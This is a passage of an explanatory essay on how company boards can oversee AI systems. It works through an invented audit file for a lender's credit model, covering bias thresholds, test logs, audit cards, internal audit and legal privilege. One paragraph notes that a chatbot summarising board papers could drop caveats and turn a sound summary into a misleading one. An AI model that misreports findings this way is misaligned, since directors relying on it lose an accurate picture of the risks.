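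This duty is not hard to meet. WilmerHale's *Sounding the Bell for Proactive Risk Oversight* (2019) points out that Delaware courts judge only whether directors made a good-faith effort to have a reporting system, not how effective it was. Boeing's board faced an oversight suit after two 737 MAX crashes and settled it in 2021. By then it had also created a committee on aircraft safety. Shareholders sued again after a panel blew out of a Boeing jet in January 2024, but the court dismissed the claims in August 2026 (Wachtell Lipton, 2026). The reforms did not prevent the accident, but they probably made it much harder to argue that the directors had acted in bad faith.

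No Delaware court had ruled on a Caremark claim about AI by May 2026, according to *How Del. Courts Will Likely Evaluate AI Oversight Claims* (Bongiorno, Perla and Lewis, 2026). Law360's *Alphabet Board Accused Of Ignoring 'Blazing Red' AI Flags* describes a similar shareholder suit in a California federal court, but that suit concerns the data Google used to train its models rather than test results. A court would probably treat the lender's credit model as a central risk, since lending is its whole business. Its directors could still satisfy Delaware law with much less than the file below, but they need the file to make a sensible decision.

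### What directors' organisations advise

*AI Governance in the Boardroom*, published by the UK's Institute of Directors in 2025, recommends testing every AI system before the company uses it. The board can then approve the system in full, narrow its use, delay it or veto it. The paper also recommends an independent review committee with staff from several departments and the power to pause or veto projects. For high-risk uses, it suggests considering an outside assessment. Its checklists give directors good questions, such as whether the company has a process for withdrawing a system that turns out to be biased, but leave the form of the answers to each company.

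The US National Association of Corporate Directors (NACD) warns against "circular governance", in which the people under oversight set its terms. *Implementing AI Governance* (Sandlin, Ludwig and van Giffen, 2025) reports an NACD survey of 211 respondents from public companies. More than 62% said their boards set aside time to discuss AI, but only 21% said their boards had audited where the company used it, which a board needs to know before it can ask for the systems' test results.

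Directors' limited understanding of AI is another weakness. The Institute of Directors surveyed nearly 700 directors and business leaders in March 2025. Half said their organisation used AI, and limited expertise among managers and boards was one of the biggest barriers to adopting it. Lawyers quoted in Law360's *How Boards Can Shrink The AI Governance Gap* made the same complaint in June 2026, although law firms that advise boards have a commercial reason to make it. The file therefore has to make sense to directors who don't know what an impact ratio is.

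### The lender's results

The lender's bias figures come from its two groups of 1,000 applicants and also imply an accuracy of 82.5%. The rest of the file, including the thresholds, the later quarter, the explanation test and the dates, is invented to show what such a file could contain.

The first entry identifies the system as version 3.2 of the credit model, which the lender has used since January 2025 for personal loans of up to $30,000. The model refuses anyone whose predicted risk of default is above 0.52. The entry includes these details because the test results apply only to this version, cut-off and set of loans. If the lender moved the cut-off to 0.45, every figure in the table would change.

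The audit committee, the directors who oversee the company's accounts and controls, approved four thresholds on 1 September 2026, before testing began in October.

| Test | Threshold | Result | 95% range | Met? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Impact ratio, group B against group A | At least 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.63 to 0.78 | No |
| Gap between groups in the share of good payers approved | At most 0.05 | 0.00 | Up to 0.055 either way | Yes, narrowly |
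| Fall in accuracy between the first and third quarters of 2025 | At most 3 points | 6.5 points (82.5% to 76%) | 4.0 to 9.0 points | No |
| Main reasons in refusal letters confirmed by a removal test | At least 90% | 78% (156 of 200) | 72% to 84% | No |

The ranges help directors avoid reading too much into any one figure. The whole range for the impact ratio is below 0.80, so chance is unlikely to explain the low ratio. The measured gap in approvals of good payers is zero, but the sample is slightly too small to rule out a gap above the threshold. The lender would need about 3,300 applicants in each group to reduce the margin of error on that gap from 0.055 to 0.03.

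The file breaks down the fall in accuracy by group. In group A, accuracy went from 80% to 79%, which could easily be chance. In group B, it went from 85% to 73%. From the average of 76% alone, directors would have seen that the model was getting worse, but not that nearly all the extra errors concerned group B.

The testers ran the removal test on 200 refusals. They counted a letter's main reason as confirmed if replacing that factor with a typical value lowered the predicted risk at least as much as replacing any other factor. Forty-four letters failed, and in 31 of those, postcode had the largest effect but the letter gave a different main reason. Some of the 44 reasons may still be true, because the test can miss factors that duplicate each other. But the same mismatch in 31 letters looks like a fault in the tool that writes them.

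### Missing data

The file records missing group data on a separate line. The lender received 2,300 applications in the first quarter but could not establish the group of 300 applicants, 120 of whom it approved, so the table leaves them out. Holding group A's approval rate at 0.50, the impact ratio could be as low as 0.59 if group B included all 180 refused applicants of unknown group and none of the approved ones. It would be 0.84 in the opposite case. To reach 0.80, at least 84 of the 120 approved applicants would have to belong to group B, and most of the 180 refused ones would have to not belong to it. That is possible but unlikely, so the missing applicants probably don't change the verdict.

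The other gap is more serious. The figure showing equal treatment of good payers is the most reassuring in the file but also the least certain, because it depends on an estimate for the 1,150 refused applicants, who have no repayment records. The lender estimates that 100 of the 650 people it refused in group B would have repaid. If the true number were 200, the lender would have approved 300 of the group's 500 good payers, a rate of 0.60 instead of 0.75. It could improve the estimate by lending small sums to a random sample of people just below its standard, though some of those loans would not be repaid.

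### The rest of the file

| Entry | Contents (invented) |
|---|---|
| Not tested | Age, disability and combinations of groups; deliberate manipulation by applicants or brokers; whether loan officers make better decisions with the model's explanations |
| Who tested | An outside firm tested bias and explanations; the lender's own validators tested accuracy |
| Who appointed and paid | The audit committee chose the firm; the lender paid a fixed fee before seeing the results |
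| Access | All decisions from the two quarters and unlimited queries, but not the model's code; the lender refused one request, for its complaints records |
| Who can publish | The firm, after 30 days in which the lender can remove personal data and trade secrets but cannot edit findings |
| Management's reply | Accepts the accuracy and explanation findings; disputes the impact ratio threshold |
| Corrective action | Replace the tool that writes refusal reasons (head of customer operations, 29 January 2027); build a version without postcode and compare it with 3.2 (head of modelling, 26 February 2027); explain the fall in accuracy for group B (chief risk officer, 26 February 2027) |
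| Retest | After any new version, cut-off, loan type or data source; if the share of approved loans repaid falls by 3 points in either group; otherwise within 12 months |

The lender chose and paid the firm, so this is still a commissioned audit. The audit committee's involvement makes it somewhat more independent than if the head of lending had picked the firm. The lender's refusal to supply complaints records belongs in the file because directors may want to know why.

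Management has a good argument about the impact ratio. On the lender's estimates, even a model that made no errors would score 0.67, so a model could meet the 0.80 threshold only by approving more bad payers in group B or refusing more good ones in group A. The audit committee should perhaps have seen this in September. But lowering the threshold to 0.65 now and recording a pass would be a mistake. The file should show the miss alongside management's argument, and the committee can set a better threshold for the next test. The argument also doesn't explain why postcode has so much influence. A version of the model without postcode might predict nearly as well and refuse fewer people in group B.

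Each corrective action has one owner and a due date, so directors know whom to ask if it is late. Without these, a promised repair can go unfinished, as the automation of JPMorgan's spreadsheets did.

With this file, the directors would find it hard to justify approving the model unchanged, because US lenders must give accurate reasons for refusals. Stopping it would send every application back to loan officers, whose decisions nobody has tested for bias. A sensible compromise would be to let the model keep approving loans of up to $10,000, which limits the damage from its falling accuracy. An officer would review every refusal and check the stated reason before the letter goes out. The directors would reconsider in March, after the repairs and a retest.

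### Two summaries of the same results

Most directors will read the summary first, and some will read nothing else.

| Misleading summary | Sound summary |
|---|---|
| An outside audit confirms that our credit model treats creditworthy applicants from both groups equally, and it is 82.5% accurate. | The model missed three of its four thresholds. It approves group B at 0.70 times group A's rate; accuracy fell from 82.5% to 76%, mostly in group B; and we could not confirm the main reason in 22% of refusal letters. Good payers seem to fare equally, but this depends on estimates. We recommend restricting the model until a retest in March. |

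Management could defend every part of the misleading summary, but the summary omits the impact ratio, the later quarter and the letters, and it presents an estimate as a finding. A hurried reader would also assume that the outside firm measured the accuracy, when the lender's own staff did. The sound summary is about three times as long, which is reasonable for a decision that affects thousands of applicants.

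Directors can also create a bad summary by pasting a long report into a chatbot. In *ASIC v Bekier*, an Australian case about the directors of a casino company, the court accepted that directors use AI to get through board papers. According to *AI in the boardroom* (Neely, 2026), it objected to a "quiet normalisation of private reliance" on such summaries without an agreed policy. Neely admits that the ruling does not make a board liable for using a summary tool. Still, a chatbot could easily turn the sound summary into the misleading one by dropping the caveats, and each director might then discuss a slightly different version of the results.

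### The documents behind the summary

A director who doubts the summary should be able to trace each figure to its source. The lender would need four documents for this. Most of them would already exist in some form in a bank's validation reports or in the technical file required by Annex IV of the EU's AI Act.

The builder writes a model card, a short description of what the model is for, what data it learned from and how well it performs for different groups. Margaret Mitchell and colleagues proposed the format in 2019, and AI companies now publish versions of it for their major models. A model card helps the board find out what the builder intended, but like any builder's own test, it is not independent evidence.

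An audit card describes the test instead of the model. *Audit Cards* (Staufer, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) proposes that it cover who the auditors were, what they examined and how, what access and resources they had, how the company chose and paid them, and whether anyone reviewed their work. The auditors should also justify their choices and state their assumptions and limitations. The lender's card would show the refused complaints records and the estimate for 1,150 applicants alongside the results.

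Staufer and colleagues checked 20 reports on advanced AI models from 2023 to 2025, by developers and outside testers, for this information. Only three covered auditor selection, conflicts of interest or contracts, and those three mostly described people hired for comparison tests rather than the auditors. Seven described the access or resources the testers had. None stated what would make its results obsolete, which is why the lender's file has an entry for retests. The scores measured only how thorough the reports were, so a report that explained why nobody had reviewed it could get full marks. Staufer and colleagues also concede that an auditor's disclosures are hard to verify and that filling in the card takes time from testing.

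The test log lists every run, including failed and abandoned ones, with its date, model version, data and result. Without it, a team can repeat a test until it passes and report only the pass. Suppose the true impact ratio is 0.70 and the team tests samples of 50 applicants per group. By chance, roughly 29% of samples would give a ratio of at least 0.80. A team that drew five samples would have about an 80% chance of getting at least one pass, which it could truthfully report. With the log, the board would also see the failed runs.

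The auditor's full report contains the methods, the calculations and any disagreements with management. Most directors won't read it, but the audit committee should receive it unedited, at the same time as management. If management receives it a month earlier, directors cannot tell whether it changed in between.

### A direct line to the board

Suppose the lender's validator finds the impact ratio of 0.70 and tells the head of modelling. The head of modelling tells the head of lending that the ratio is low but good payers fare equally. The head of lending tells the chief executive that the fairness results are mixed. The board hears that the model has passed an equal-treatment test, so the directors don't learn that there is a problem, even though nobody has lied.

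A tester who reports directly to the audit committee can prevent this. The committee would appoint the tester, approve any dismissal, and meet the tester without managers present. Management could reply to findings but not rewrite them. This is the usual arrangement for internal audit. Schuett (2023), in *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function*, argues that companies building the most advanced models should adopt it too, partly because the people who develop a model often also evaluate it and may play down worrying results. Internal audit could also be a trusted contact for an engineer who thinks a manager is hiding a problem.

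Schuett acknowledges that senior managers often find informal ways to influence internal auditors, whatever the organisation chart looks like. He adds that internal audit slows down decisions and that few people know both auditing and AI. Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025), in *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, suggest that a company employ its own chief auditor and hire outside specialists for technical work. They also note that tests of a model become outdated much faster than checks of who has authority to stop it. The lender might therefore test the model every quarter and review its approval procedure once a year.

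The European Union's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI, meaning models that can do many different tasks, includes a version of this reporting line. Providers can use the code to show that they comply with the AI Act. The code's *Safety & Security Chapter*, published by the European Commission, applies only to the most advanced models, and the experts who led the drafting assumed it would cover about 5 to 15 companies. Under the chapter, each company is to make someone, such as the head of internal audit, responsible for assuring the board in its supervisory role, or another suitable independent body, that its risk management is adequate. That person is supported by an internal audit function or equivalent and, "as appropriate", by outside assurance. In smaller companies, the board can review risk management itself.

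The code's wording lets a company decide that little outside assurance is appropriate, and lets it give the job to a board subcommittee instead of a professional auditor. In October 2026 the European Commission published *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice*, a report on how to interpret this part of the code. The report concentrates on the allocation of responsibilities, where clarification is most needed, and provides a detailed checklist. Neither the code nor the report binds the lender, and the code covers large-scale dangers rather than loan refusals. The lender could still copy the arrangement cheaply, since it probably already has an internal auditor.

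### Can the file be used against the lender?

A lawyer might advise the lender not to write any of this down, because a refused applicant who sues could demand the file and show a jury the ratio of 0.70. Shareholders could use it too, since they often build Caremark claims on company records that Delaware law entitles them to inspect (Larkin, Bookout and Bannon, *Delaware Court of Chancery Dismisses Caremark Board Oversight Claim Against Boeing*, 2026). Informal records carry the same risk. Kobre & Kim's *Managing AI Governance Risks as U.S. Courts Expand Scrutiny of Corporate Decision-Making* (2026) warns that courts may admit a company's AI prompts and chat logs as evidence.

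The objection is serious. A lender that measures a ratio of 0.70 and does nothing may be in a worse position than one that never measured it, because the file proves that the directors knew. Fear of this probably discourages companies from testing.

Many companies respond by testing under legal privilege, the rule that keeps a client's communications with a lawyer confidential. The lender's lawyer hires the testing firm, receives its report and uses the results to advise the board. This can be a sensible way to investigate a suspected breach of the law, since the lender can speak frankly about how bad the problem is before deciding what to do.

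Privilege protects less than companies may hope. In the United States it covers communications made to get legal advice, but not the underlying facts, so the applicant's lawyers could obtain the lender's decisions and calculate the 0.70 themselves. A court may also decide that a routine quarterly test is ordinary business, whoever commissioned it. A lender that cites a favourable test in its defence or advertising risks having to disclose the rest. Secrecy can also make the model harder to fix, because the engineers responsible may not be allowed to read the findings.

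Avoiding the file would not make the directors safe either. A board that never asks for test results on its most important system starts to resemble Blue Bell's, and directors who ask for the results and then ignore them have knowingly disregarded a warning. The file protects them only if they act on it, so the corrective actions and dates matter as much to a court as to the board.

The lender can reasonably keep two sets of papers. The measurements, test log and repair notes would be ordinary business records, written on the assumption that a judge may read them. The lawyer's opinion on whether 0.70 breaks the law, and how much a lawsuit might cost, would go in a separate privileged memo. Directors would receive both sets, and the engineers would receive everything they need for the repairs.
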